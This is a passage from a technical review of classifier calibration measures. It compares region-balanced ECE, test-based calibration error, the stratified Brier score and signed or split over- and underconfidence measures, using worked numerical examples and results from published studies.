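The result also depends directly on the base rate. If the rare class made up 10% of the cases and the bin sizes and gaps stayed the same, α would be about 0.47 and the measure would fall to 0.06, while ECE would not change. Someone tracking the measure over time could therefore see a large change caused only by a shift in the base rate.

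### Region-balanced ECE

The simplest way to make small bins visible is to weight all bins equally. Dawkins and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Region-dependent temperature scaling for certainty calibration and application to class-imbalanced token classification*, do this with region-balanced ECE:

region-balanced ECE = (1/|Θ|) Σ_{b in Θ} | gap_b |,

where Θ is the set of bins that contain enough cases and |Θ| is how many such bins there are. They used 20 equal-width bins and required 40 cases in each. The average in the Canadian mining study also weighted its bins equally.

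Dawkins and Nejadgholi studied named entity recognition, in which a model labels each word as part of a name, such as a person's or place's, or as outside any name. Most words are outside, and models classify them with very high confidence. They argue that a confidence of 99.9% instead of the correct 99.8% makes no difference to a person who checks uncertain answers, but 79% instead of 71% does. Yet the first error can contribute more to ECE because so many words have confidence that high. They illustrate this with two classifiers that both have an ECE of 0.016 and place 90% of their answers above a confidence of 0.95. One has small gaps between confidence and accuracy at every confidence level and a region-balanced ECE of 0.016, while the other has large gaps at medium confidence and a region-balanced ECE of 0.115.

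They then tested models in six settings, including news text, social media posts and scientific articles about genes. Before recalibration, region-balanced ECE was between 2.3 and 6 times as large as ECE. For a model trained on broadcast news and tested on telephone conversations, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.0095 to 0.0072 but raised region-balanced ECE from 0.057 to 0.060.

Dawkins and Nejadgholi's recalibration method uses a higher temperature for more confident answers, so it corrects those answers more strongly. On the news text, ordinary temperature scaling used a temperature of 1.28 for every answer, while the new method used about 1.21 at a confidence of 0.5 and 1.42 at 0.99. The new method had the lowest region-balanced ECE of the tested methods in all six settings, and a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling in four.

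Equal weights make region-balanced ECE sensitive to noise. In the example with 99% of the cases at a gap of 0.01 and 1% at 0.5, region-balanced ECE is 0.255, the plain average of the two gaps, so the small bin gets half the weight. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, 100 of them in the small bin, and that this bin's predictions are instead perfectly calibrated, with a true frequency of 0.4. Chance would still produce an expected gap of about 0.04 in the bin, which would add 0.02 to region-balanced ECE but only 0.0004 to ECE.

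Requiring at least 40 cases per bin removes the worst noise, but much remains. With 40 answers and a true accuracy of 0.5, the observed accuracy will differ from the true accuracy by about 0.06 on average through chance alone. Reducing that gap to 0.01 would take about 1,600 answers in the bin.

The minimum can also make the measure change abruptly when a bin falls just below it. If the test set in the example had 3,900 cases instead of 10,000, the small bin would hold only 39 and the measure would leave it out. Region-balanced ECE would fall from 0.255 to 0.01, although the classifier had not changed. Reports of the measure should therefore list the bins it left out.

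The manual of an R package on CRAN describes an "average calibration error" (ACE) that gives every non-empty bin the same weight. Adaptive Calibration Error has the same abbreviation, so a reader who sees "ACE" has to check which one the author computed.

Giving small bins more weight helps only if the errors on the rare class fall in small bins. When a model gives all 10,000 patients a probability of 0.001, every prediction falls in one bin, so ECE, imbalanced calibration error and region-balanced ECE are all 0.009. These measures are much better at revealing false alarms among high scores than missed positives among thousands of low scores.

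### Test-based calibration error

Test-based calibration error, which Matsubara and colleagues proposed, deals with small probabilities by using a statistical test in place of the absolute gap. The analyst computes it for a two-class task in four steps:

1. Sort the cases by their predicted probability of the positive class and divide them into bins.
2. Count the positives in each bin.
3. For each prediction in the bin, calculate how likely a count at least as unusual as the observed one would be if every case in that bin had this probability of being positive. If the answer is below 5%, reject the prediction. This calculation is called a binomial test.
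4. Report the percentage of all predictions that the test rejected.

As a formula,

test-based calibration error = (100/N) Σ_b Σ_{i in b} R(b, f_i),

where R(b, f_i) is 1 if the test rejects the prediction f_i, given the outcomes in bin b, and 0 otherwise.

The model gave all 10,000 patients a probability of 0.001, which implies about 10 cases of the disease, but there are 100. Chance almost never produces such a large difference, so the test rejects every prediction and the measure is 100%. It would be 0% for a model that gave every patient the correct probability, 0.01. The two models' ECEs, 0.009 and 0, make them look almost equally good.

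The test also distinguishes between two gaps that count nearly equally in ECE. In a bin of 1,000 cases, a prediction of 0.49 implies 490 positives. If there are 500, the test does not reject the prediction, because the count typically varies by about 16. A prediction of 0.0001 implies 0.1 positives, so the test rejects it if there are 10.

Matsubara and colleagues choose the bins with a modified form of isotonic regression. Their algorithm merges neighbouring cases so that the share of positives rises from one bin to the next, but keeps each bin between 5% and 20% of the data. These limits sometimes force small violations of this order.

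In the simulation, ECE was almost the same for the calibrated model on balanced data and the model whose predicted probabilities were about half the correct values. Test-based calibration error was 7% for the calibrated model and 92% for the other.

They also trained five kinds of model on nine imbalanced data sets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Two of these, abalone and webpage, show how the measures can disagree.

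| Model | Abalone: test-based error | Abalone: ECE | Webpage: test-based error | Webpage: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.3% | 0.014 | 40.2% | 0.0044 |
| Support vector machine | 47.2% | 0.044 | 59.8% | 0.0043 |
| Random forest | 33.9% | 0.013 | 99.7% | 0.023 |
| Gradient boosting | 4.9% | 0.018 | 71.1% | 0.0086 |
| Neural network | 3.8% | 0.017 | 49.8% | 0.0090 |

On the abalone data set, ECE ranks the random forest first, although the test rejects a third of its predictions. The test-based measure and Adaptive Calibration Error both rank the neural network first. Most predictions fall in a single equal-width bin, where errors can cancel.

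On the webpage dataset, four of the five models have an ECE below 0.01, which would normally be considered good calibration. But the test rejects at least 40% of each model's predictions. This is good evidence that a model with a low ECE can still have detectable errors. It doesn't show that the errors are large enough to matter, because the measure counts rejected predictions without considering how far off each one is.

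Large groups still dominate the result. In the fraud example, if the 1,000 flagged payments had their own bin, the test would reject that bin and accept the other 99,000 payments. The measure would be 1%, even though the model overstates the chance of fraud by 0.5 for the flagged payments, which are the only ones anyone acts on.

The measure is slow because it tests each prediction separately. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with dogs as the positive class, it took an average of 72 seconds on one processor, while ECE took 0.5 seconds. Lane considers this reasonable for testing a finished model, but suspects that the measure's complicated definition will limit its use. In this test, where the imbalance was mild (dogs made up 12.5% of the images), the two measures ranked the five networks almost identically, so the extra computation brought little benefit.

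### How the test's verdict depends on sample size

A statistical test detects smaller errors as the sample grows, so a model's test-based calibration error can vary widely with the size of the test set. Matsubara and colleagues varied that size for a calibrated model and for one trained on 50% positives but tested on 40%.

| Test cases | Test-based error, calibrated | Test-based error, miscalibrated | ECE, calibrated | ECE, miscalibrated |
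|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 0.092 | 0.107 |
| 600 | 1.0% | 14.2% | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| 6,000 | 7.3% | 96.1% | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| 60,000 | 19.1% | 99.8% | 0.004 | 0.092 |

With 60 cases, there is too little evidence for the test to reject any prediction, so both models get a perfect score, but with 6,000 their scores differ clearly. ECE also needs a large sample, but as the sample grows, it approaches a value close to zero for the calibrated model and about 0.09 for the other.

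More surprisingly, the calibrated model's test-based error gets worse with more data. The test compares each prediction with the frequency of positives in its whole bin, and these can differ even under perfect calibration. Suppose a calibrated model's predictions in one bin are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.3, so that 25% of the cases are positive. With 100 cases, the test can't distinguish 0.2 or 0.3 from 0.25 and rejects nothing. With 10,000 cases, it rejects more than 80% of the predictions, including almost all those below 0.24 or above 0.26, although every prediction is correct. In the simulation, the number of bins stayed in the same range as the data grew, so the bins did not become narrower.

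Wide bins make this problem severe. When Matsubara and colleagues required at least 3,000 of 6,000 cases in each bin, which allows two bins at most, the test rejected 92% of the calibrated model's predictions. With their recommended 5 to 20 bins, it rejected 7%. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.1% reduced the share of predictions rejected from 7.3% to 1.5% for the calibrated model and from 96% to 78% for the miscalibrated model.

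Matsubara and colleagues claim that the measure has a consistent scale under class imbalance. In their results, this is only roughly true for calibrated models, which scored between 7% and 19% at base rates from 50% down to 2%. The scale is less consistent for miscalibrated models. On test data with a base rate of 2%, a model trained at a base rate of 4% scored 57% and one trained at 1% scored 92%, although both were wrong by about a factor of two, in opposite directions. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same test set with the same bins.

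The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, an older test that is popular in medicine, takes a similar approach. In Lane's notation, with c_b for the mean predicted probability in bin b, it is

Σ_b n_b × gap_b² / [c_b(1 − c_b)].

Dividing by c_b(1 − c_b) makes a gap count more when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. With 10,000 cases in one bin, a prediction of 0.49 with an observed frequency of 0.50 contributes about 4. A prediction of 0.001 with an observed frequency of 0.01 contributes about 811, even though its gap is slightly smaller (0.009 rather than 0.01). The statistic also grows with the number of cases, and Lane warns that in large data sets it is highly sensitive to small errors.

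### Scoring only the true members of the rare class

It may seem natural to check a model's probabilities for a rare class by looking only at the cases that belong to it. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, argue that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities of rare-class cases, even when their overall calibration seems good. They proposed the stratified Brier score, which computes the mean squared error separately for each true class. For the N₊ positive cases, it is

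stratified Brier score = (1/N₊) Σ_{positives} (1 − f_i)².

The measure is still in use. Więckowska, Kubiak and Guzik (2025), in *Prediction error of the reference model in each class*, applied it to data in which the event class ranged from 1% to 99% of cases.

The stratified Brier score prevents the common class from hiding errors on the rare one, but it also penalises perfectly calibrated models. Suppose a forecaster gives 500 of 10,000 cases a probability of 0.2, and 100 of these are positive. The other 9,500 get a probability of 0, and none is positive. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so positive-class ECE is 0. But because every positive case received a probability of 0.2, the stratified Brier score for positives is 0.8², or 0.64. This makes the forecaster appear to underestimate the rare class badly, even though no one with only the same information could give these cases a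 more accurate probability.

This happens with any calibrated forecaster who is not always certain. Among the cases with a score of s, a share s is positive, so the average score of the positives is

E[f | Y = 1] = E[f²] / π,

where π is the base rate. In the example, E[f²] is 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.2. The average reaches 1 only if every forecast is 0 or 1. For calibrated forecasts, it therefore measures how well the forecaster separates the classes. A low average among the positives, together with good overall calibration, is what one should expect when rare cases are hard to recognise.

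Choosing a model by this score would favor exaggerated forecasts. If the forecaster raised the 500 forecasts from 0.2 to 1, the score for positives would improve from 0.64 to a perfect 0, but ECE would rise from 0 to 0.04 because 400 of the 500 cases are negative.

Including the negatives with equal weight doesn't solve the problem. The average of the two classes' scores is 0.32 for the honest forecasts and 0.02 for the exaggerated ones. The forecast that minimises this average for the 500 cases is 0.96 rather than 0.2. A model trained on rebalanced data would also learn 0.96, because giving both classes equal weight has the same effect as making them equally common.

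The score also depends heavily on the base rate. A model that predicts the base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its score for positives is 0.25 when half of the cases are positive and 0.98 when 1% are.

A sound check of calibration groups cases by something known at prediction time, such as the score or the predicted class. For example, it can measure how often forecasts of 0.2 come true. Grouping by outcome uses information that was not available when the forecast was made, and the same mistake produced the 60.35% error among intensive-care patients who had the condition. The stratified Brier score can still describe how well a model identifies the members of each class, but it does not measure calibration.

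### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Problem addressed | New weakness | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise ECE | Errors cancel between classes | At most 2/K, so tiny with many classes; still hides under-prediction of rare classes | All class probabilities; enough members of every class |
| Size-weighted ECE | Errors cancel between classes | Rare classes carry almost no weight | All class probabilities; mainly members of common classes |
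| Contraharmonic ECE | Averaging hides a few badly calibrated classes | Gives extra weight to errors inflated by chance | All class probabilities; enough members of every class |
| Thresholded class-wise measure | Near-zero probabilities swamp the rest | Leaves out rare-class predictions below the threshold | All class probabilities; enough cases above the threshold |
| ECE@k | Low-scoring cases swamp the high-scoring ones | Positives outside the top k have no effect | Outcomes for the top k cases |
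| Imbalanced calibration error | Small bins carry little weight | Changes with the base rate even when the gaps do not | Class frequencies; enough cases in the small bins |
| Region-balanced ECE | Small bins carry little weight | Noisy; leaves out bins below the minimum size | At least 40 cases per bin, and about 1,600 for a chance gap of 0.01 |
| Test-based calibration error | Small probabilities make small gaps | Depends on sample size and bin width; does not measure the size of errors | Several thousand cases in Matsubara and colleagues' simulation |
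| Stratified Brier score | The common class dominates the average | Penalises calibrated models and rewards exaggeration | Enough members of each true class |

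## Whether over- and under-confidence should count the same

Suppose one model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, while another gives every answer 0.7 and is right 90% of the time. Confidence minus accuracy is +0.2 for the first model and −0.2 for the second, so both have an ECE of 0.20. But the overconfident model makes three times as many errors as its confidence implies (30% instead of 10%), while the underconfident model makes a third as many (10% instead of 30%).

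Critics make three complaints about this equal treatment, often without distinguishing them. The first is that ECE does not show the direction of the error, and the second is that it counts a gap between confidence and accuracy the same at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95. The third is that ECE penalizes dangerous errors too little, but some critics who make this complaint confuse overconfidence with over-prediction.

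### ECE hides the direction of the error

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested three older language models. Two tended to be overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while the third was somewhat underconfident on short trivia questions. ECE alone would not have shown this difference, because it ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

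The direction of miscalibration in image networks has also changed over time. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer networks are underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%. An older network, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate (81.8%) but had an ECE of only 3.8%. ConvNeXt's ECE is within the 4% to 10% range that Guo and colleagues measured on most of their data sets in 2017, but their networks were overconfident.

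Knowing whether a network is over- or under-confident also helps predict how its calibration will change on unfamiliar images. Such images usually lower accuracy more than confidence, which makes an overconfident network worse calibrated but can bring an underconfident one closer to calibration. Hekler and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs in the same classes. ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

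Recalibration on familiar images can remove this margin. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. But when Hekler and colleagues applied the same method to EVA, another of the newer networks, and then tested it on heavily distorted images, recalibration raised its ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest.

The complaint that ECE hides the direction of miscalibration is correct, but authors can easily fix this by reporting the sign of the gaps or printing a reliability diagram next to the ECE. The complaint is not evidence that one direction should count for more than the other.

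### The same gap at 0.55 and at 0.95

Martin-Maroto and colleagues object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence. At a confidence of 0.95, an accuracy of 0.90 means 10% of the answers are wrong instead of 5%, twice as many as expected. At a confidence of 0.55, an accuracy of 0.50 means 50% are wrong instead of 45%, an increase of only a ninth. They argue for judging a gap relative to 1 − c, the expected error rate at confidence c. On that scale the gap is 0.05/0.05 = 1 at the higher confidence and 0.05/0.45 ≈ 0.11 at the lower one.

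This complaint is about where on the scale an error occurs, not its direction. It also applies to underconfidence, since a model with an accuracy of 0.99 at a confidence of 0.95 makes a fifth of the errors its confidence implies. As with the rare disease, the problem is that ECE uses differences rather than ratios.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues add that most cases lie at low confidence, so ECE mainly reflects errors where they are least dangerous, but evidence from real networks suggests that most cases lie at high confidence. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) reports that most of its image networks' confidences fell in one or two of 15 bins. Gupta and Ramdas found about 92% of a ResNet's answers in the top bin. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) tested a network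 that tells cats from dogs and another that detects sensitive online comments. Both networks gave most cases a positive-class probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, which means a confidence of at least 0.9 in the chosen class.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues' own results count against their premise. Their classifiers had an average accuracy of 0.855 on fifteen real data sets. If average confidence was similar, at most 36% of the answers could have had a confidence below 0.6, and only if all the others had a confidence of 1. The premise does hold for some of their simulated data, where confidences cluster near 0.1, but a two-class model's confidence in its chosen class is always at least 0.5.

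The premise would also be true of the positive-class probabilities for a rare event, since most of them lie near 0. But a probability of 0.01 that the event will happen is a confidence of 0.99 that it will not, so these predictions lie at the high end of the confidence scale.

Counting equal gaps equally can make overconfidence look small even when confident answers contribute most of the ECE. Suppose a model gives 95% of its answers a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 97% of them. It gives the rest a confidence of 0.6 and is right on half of them. The confident answers contribute 0.019 to ECE and the others 0.005, for a total of 0.024. The total is small even though the confident answers are wrong three times as often as expected, because ECE uses the difference between the actual and expected error rates (3% and 1%) rather than their ratio.

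### Overconfidence and over-prediction

A detector that gives an event a probability of 0.02 when the true frequency is 0.10 under-predicts the event and is overconfident that the event won't happen. The forecaster who gave rain too low a probability made the same error. The table shows all four combinations.

| Stated probability of the event | True frequency | Error about the event | Error about the favoured outcome |
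|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | Under-prediction | Overconfidence that nothing will happen |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | Over-prediction | Underconfidence that nothing will happen |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Under-prediction | Underconfidence that the event will happen |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | Over-prediction | Overconfidence that the event will happen |

The two pairs of terms agree only when the stated probability is above 0.5. Berta and colleagues distinguish them by defining over- and underconfidence in terms of the class with the higher predicted probability. They have to exclude a probability of exactly 0.5 because both classes are then equally likely.

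Sumler and colleagues are less careful. They describe points above the diagonal of a reliability diagram as underconfident and points below it as overconfident. That rule works if the diagram shows confidence in the chosen class, but theirs shows the probability of one fixed class. One of their models classifies Portuguese sentences as hate speech or not. Among sentences with a predicted probability of hate speech below 0.1, hate speech was about 5 percentage points more common than predicted, and among those above 0.9 it was about 30 points less common. By their rule the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, although it assigned too high a probability to those sentences being harmless. It was overconfident in both bins, as their own proposed measure, the entropic calibration difference, indicates.

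This matters most for rare events, because nearly all predictions favour "no event". Overconfidence in those predictions means that the event is more common than the model predicts, which leads to missed cases. Underconfidence leads to false alarms, because the event is rarer than predicted. The detector that gave every negative case a probability of 0.3 was underconfident, and a doctor who treated everyone above 0.1 would have treated 9,900 healthy people. Someone who wants to prevent missed cases or false alarms needs to know whether the model overestimates or underestimates the event's probability.

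### Confidence in wrong answers

Some authors use the same words for something else again. Wenger and colleagues adopt definitions from research on active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label for it:

overconfidence = E[confidence | the answer is wrong],

underconfidence = E[1 − confidence | the answer is right].

By these definitions, the model whose confidence is always 0.9 has an overconfidence of 0.9 and an underconfidence of 0.1, and the model whose confidence is always 0.7 has 0.7 and 0.3. A model can thus be both overconfident and underconfident, and a calibrated model usually is. Wenger and colleagues consider a case in which the true probability of one class is always 0.75. A model that always predicts 0.75 for that class is perfectly calibrated, but its overconfidence is 0.75 and its underconfidence is 0.25, and it can lower one only by raising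 the other.

They also prove a link to ECE:

| overconfidence × error rate − underconfidence × accuracy | ≤ ECE.

For the model with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%, the left side is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.20. Their proof shows that the left side always equals the absolute difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. The two quantities therefore measure miscalibration only when combined. On its own, high confidence in wrong answers has the same flaw as the stratified Brier score, which also groups cases by outcome. For example, a calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.99 should still get about ten of them wrong, all with high confidence.

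### The argument that underconfidence is safer

Sumler and colleagues argue that a measure should penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, because they would rather have a model that is unsure of the right class than one that confidently picks the wrong one. They accept that an underconfident model is overcautious and uses its data inefficiently.

They take this preference for underconfidence from target tracking, which estimates the position and speed of a moving object from noisy measurements. The preference has a clear justification in that setting. A tracker combines each new measurement with its previous estimate, and if it is overconfident in that estimate, it gives new measurements too little weight. Its errors can then grow until it loses the object. An underconfident tracker gives new measurements too much weight, so its estimates are noisier than necessary, but it can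 still correct itself. A classifier that judges each case separately has no such feedback, so preferring underconfidence in classifiers needs a different justification.

Sumler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether it is safe for a plane to land, where overconfidence in the wrong answer could be fatal. The danger comes only from overconfidence that landing is safe. If the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.98 when the true frequency is 0.90, planes may land when they should not. If it gives "safe" a probability of 0.02 when the true frequency is 0.10, it is just as overconfident, but the likely result is an unnecessary delay. A measure that penalises all overconfidence more heavily would therefore only partly address the danger.

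Hekler and colleagues likewise suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where people often prefer cautious predictions. Their results on unfamiliar images give this some support, since such images cause overconfidence and the underconfident networks had a margin against it. But their experiments measured calibration, not the results of medical decisions. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, mention that overconfidence can lead to harmful errors and that underconfidence can keep people from taking beneficial actions.

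### What each error costs in a decision

A simple decision shows how the costs of over- and under-confidence compare. An office can let a model handle each case automatically or send it to a person for review. A review costs 1 and always finds the right answer. A correct automatic answer costs nothing, and a wrong one costs L. If the model's confidence is accurate, the office should handle a case automatically when L × (1 − confidence) is less than 1.

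Suppose a wrong answer costs L = 8 when the office handles a case automatically, and reviewing a case costs 1. The overconfident model's confidence of 0.9 implies an expected cost of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the office handles its cases automatically. But 30% of its answers are wrong, so the real cost is 2.4 per case, and the office wastes 1.4 per case by not reviewing them. The underconfident model's confidence of 0.7 implies an expected cost of 2.4, so the office reviews its cases. Only 10% of its answers are wrong, so handling the cases automatically would have cost 0.8 each, and the office wastes 0.2 per case by reviewing them.

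If L is 4, the order reverses. The office handles the overconfident model's cases automatically at a real cost of 1.2, which is 0.2 more than a review. It reviews the underconfident model's cases, which wastes 0.6 because automatic answers would have cost only 0.4.

| Cost of a wrong automatic answer | Waste per case, overconfident model | Waste per case, underconfident model | ECE of both |
|---|---|---|---|
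| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The two models lead to bad decisions only when L is between about 3.3 and 10. When L is 2, automatic handling is right for both models, and when L is 12, review is right for both. Within that range, underconfidence does more harm when L is below 5, and overconfidence does more when L is above 5. The safety argument therefore holds when errors do much more harm than the cautious option, but fails when errors are fairly minor or when the cautious option is itself harmful, such as surgery or closing a factory.

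People who see a model's confidence don't usually calculate expected costs, but an experiment found that overconfidence and underconfidence both did harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three choices. Each person chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

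| Average confidence | Gap | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.10 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 0 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | +0.10 | 70% | 7.2 points |

Underconfidence lowered people's accuracy by 5.4 points and overconfidence lowered it by 4.7. With 42 people in each group, chance could easily produce this difference. People with the underconfident AI rejected too much good advice, while those with the overconfident AI accepted too much bad advice. Every mistake counted the same in this task, so the result doesn't show what would happen if some mistakes were far more serious than others.

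Fewer than 30% of the people in either miscalibrated group noticed the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three quarters then recognised the problem, but they also trusted the AI's answers less, and their results did not improve significantly. An underconfident model may therefore still lead to worse results even if its users know that it is too cautious.

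### Whether a symmetric measure is neutral

A defender of ECE can reply that a general measure should penalise over- and under-confidence equally. The developers of an image network cannot know whether people will use it to sort holiday photographs or to examine medical scans, so they cannot know which error will do more harm. A measure that penalised overconfidence more would then apply one user's preferences to everyone.

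The review example gives this reply some support. Suppose a wrong answer always costs 1, and the cost of a review is equally likely to take any value between 0.1 and 0.3, the range in which the two models cause bad decisions. The overconfident and underconfident models then each waste 0.1 per case on average.

But the result depends on which cost is uncertain. Suppose instead that a review always costs 1 and the cost of an error is equally likely to be anything between 3.3 and 10, which gives the same range of ratios between the two costs as before. The overconfident model now wastes 1 per case on average, and the underconfident model wastes a third of that. Equal penalties are therefore neutral only under some assumptions about the unknown costs.

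The dispute about gaps at 0.55 and 0.95 comes from the same choice. If the loss from an error is fixed at 1, the most an overconfident answer can waste on average is the gap itself, wherever it lies on the scale, which agrees with ECE. If the loss from a review is fixed at 1, the most it can waste on average is the gap divided by 1 − c, where c is the confidence. This is the scale that Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose. A gap of 0.2 can then waste up to 2 reviews at a confidence of 0.9 and up to 20 at 0.99. An underconfident answer can waste at most the one review it causes. If the loss from an error could be extremely large and the loss from a review is always small, there is good reason to worry more about overconfidence, especially near certainty.

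An unequal penalty rewards developers for reporting confidence that differs from their best estimate. Suppose a developer thinks that a group of answers is equally likely to have an accuracy of 0.7 or 0.9. With equal penalties, the expected penalty is 0.1 for any confidence from 0.7 to 0.9, so the developer loses nothing by reporting the middle value, 0.8. If overconfidence counts double, the expected penalty is 0.15 at 0.8 but only 0.10 at 0.7, so the developer does best by reporting 0.7.

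If a developer deliberately lowered a model's confidence, users would receive probabilities with a hidden safety margin, and those who added their own margin would be cautious twice. An office that knows its costs can instead put the caution into its decision rule. If an error costs eight times as much as a review, the office should review every case with a confidence below 0.875. If an error costs twenty times as much, it should review every case below 0.95. Both rules work best with calibrated probabilities, and an office with different costs can use the same model without guessing how far its developer lowered the numbers.

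## Measures that show the direction of the error

Unlike ECE, several measures keep the sign of each gap. They differ mainly in how they weight gaps at different confidence levels, and most let opposite errors cancel.

### The signed gap

The simplest change is to leave out the absolute value:

signed gap = Σ_b (n_b / N) × gap_b.

A positive result means that the classifier is overconfident on average, and a negative one means that it is underconfident. For the 1,000 answers, the signed gap is 0.030 − 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02. Verhaeghe and colleagues, who predicted an irregular heartbeat in intensive-care patients, call this measure the expected signed calibration error, and Ao and colleagues call it the miscalibration score. Lane treats the two as the same measure, but Verhaeghe and colleagues subtract confidence from accuracy, so a positive value in their work means underconfidence.

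The choice of bins has no effect on the signed gap, because the weighted gaps always add up to average confidence minus overall accuracy, here 0.85 − 0.83. Chance doesn't push the result upwards either, because positive and negative chance errors average out, but some random variation remains. If every confidence in the example were correct, the number of right answers would have a mean of 850 and a standard deviation of about 10. The actual number, 830, is about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, which is only weak evidence that the classifier is overconfident overall.

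ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap. To prove this, let O be the total contribution of the overconfident bins to ECE and U the total contribution of the underconfident bins. Then

ECE = O + U and signed gap = O − U.

Because neither O nor U can be negative, the difference between ECE (O + U) and the absolute signed gap (|O − U|) is twice the smaller of O and U. The two measures are therefore equal only when O or U is zero, that is, when all bins with a gap err in the same direction. In the example, O is 0.035 and U is 0.015, so ECE exceeds the absolute signed gap by 2 × 0.015 = 0.03.

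A badly calibrated model can have a signed gap of zero. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.6 and gets 90% right. Confidence minus accuracy is +0.3 for the first half and −0.3 for the second, so the signed gap is 0 but ECE is 0.3.

Cancellation is even more likely when an analyst uses the probability of one fixed class instead of the confidence in the chosen class. Sumler and colleagues simulated 10,000 two-class predictions and distorted them with random noise. In the noisiest version, positive-class ECE was 0.404, but the signed gap was only 0.006 in size. The positive class was more common than predicted in all five bins below 0.5 and less common in all five above it, so the model was overconfident in every bin. A signed gap based on its confidence in the favoured class would have been about +0.404.

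The same problem occurred in real models. A model that detects sensitive online comments had an ECE of 0.046, twice the 0.023 of a model that tells cats from dogs. But its signed gap for the positive class was smaller in magnitude, 0.005 compared with 0.011, so the signed gap made the worse-calibrated model look better.

For a rare class, a ratio can be more informative than a difference. Lane lists the expected-to-observed ratio, which divides the sum of the predicted probabilities by the number of positive cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the model predicted 10 cases of a disease and there were 100, so the ratio is 0.1. This shows that the model under-predicts the disease by a factor of ten, whereas the signed gap is only −0.009. As with the signed gap, over-prediction for some patients can offset under-prediction for others.

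### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

Reporting O and U separately avoids the cancellation. In the example, overconfidence contributes 0.035 to ECE and underconfidence 0.015. Anyone who knows a model's top-label ECE, average confidence and accuracy can calculate both:

O = (ECE + signed gap) / 2 and U = (ECE − signed gap) / 2.

Berta and colleagues prove that the true calibration error of a two-class model also splits into an overconfidence part and an underconfidence part, and their method, V-ECE, can estimate each part without bins. A recalibrator fitted to other cases indicates whether each confidence is too high or too low. For the overconfidence part, V-ECE adds up confidence minus outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) over the cases whose confidence the recalibrator lowers. For the underconfidence part, it adds up outcome minus confidence over the cases whose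 confidence the recalibrator raises. Dividing each sum by the total number of cases gives the estimate. With more than two classes, the method uses the confidence in the chosen class.

If the recalibrator lowers the confidence of the groups at 0.95 and 0.55 and raises that of the group at 0.75, it gives the correct estimates, 0.035 and 0.015. If it wrongly raises the group at 0.55, the estimates fall to 0.030 and 0.010. Both fall by 0.005, so their difference is still 0.02. A poor recalibrator can therefore make both kinds of error look too small, but the difference between them stays correct as long as the recalibrator changes every confidence.

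Binned estimates of the two parts have the opposite problem, because chance inflates both. In the earlier bin of ten answers from a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected absolute gap was 0.070. Half of that comes from test sets in which the classifier looks overconfident and half from test sets in which it looks underconfident. Two small parts of similar size may therefore be noise. Berta and colleagues' benchmark compared only estimates of the total error, so it doesn't show how accurately V-ECE estimates each part on real models.

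An older measure counts only overconfidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) introduced the overconfidence error in *On Mixup Training*, a study of training image networks on blends of two pictures. It multiplies each positive gap by the bin's mean confidence:

overconfidence error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × confidence_b × max(gap_b, 0).

For the 1,000 answers, the overconfidence error is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.031. The extra factor of confidence has little effect, since it gives a gap at 0.95 less than twice the weight of a gap at 0.55. A developer can reduce the overconfidence error to zero by lowering every confidence far enough, so it makes sense only alongside a measure of underconfidence.

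### The miscalibration score for each class

Ao and colleagues also compute the signed gap separately for each class and combine the results. With s_k for the signed gap among the cases of class k, K₊ for the number of overconfident classes and K₋ for the number of underconfident ones, their class-weighted score is

(K₊/K) × Σ_over (n_k/N) × s_k + (K₋/K) × Σ_under (n_k/N) × s_k.

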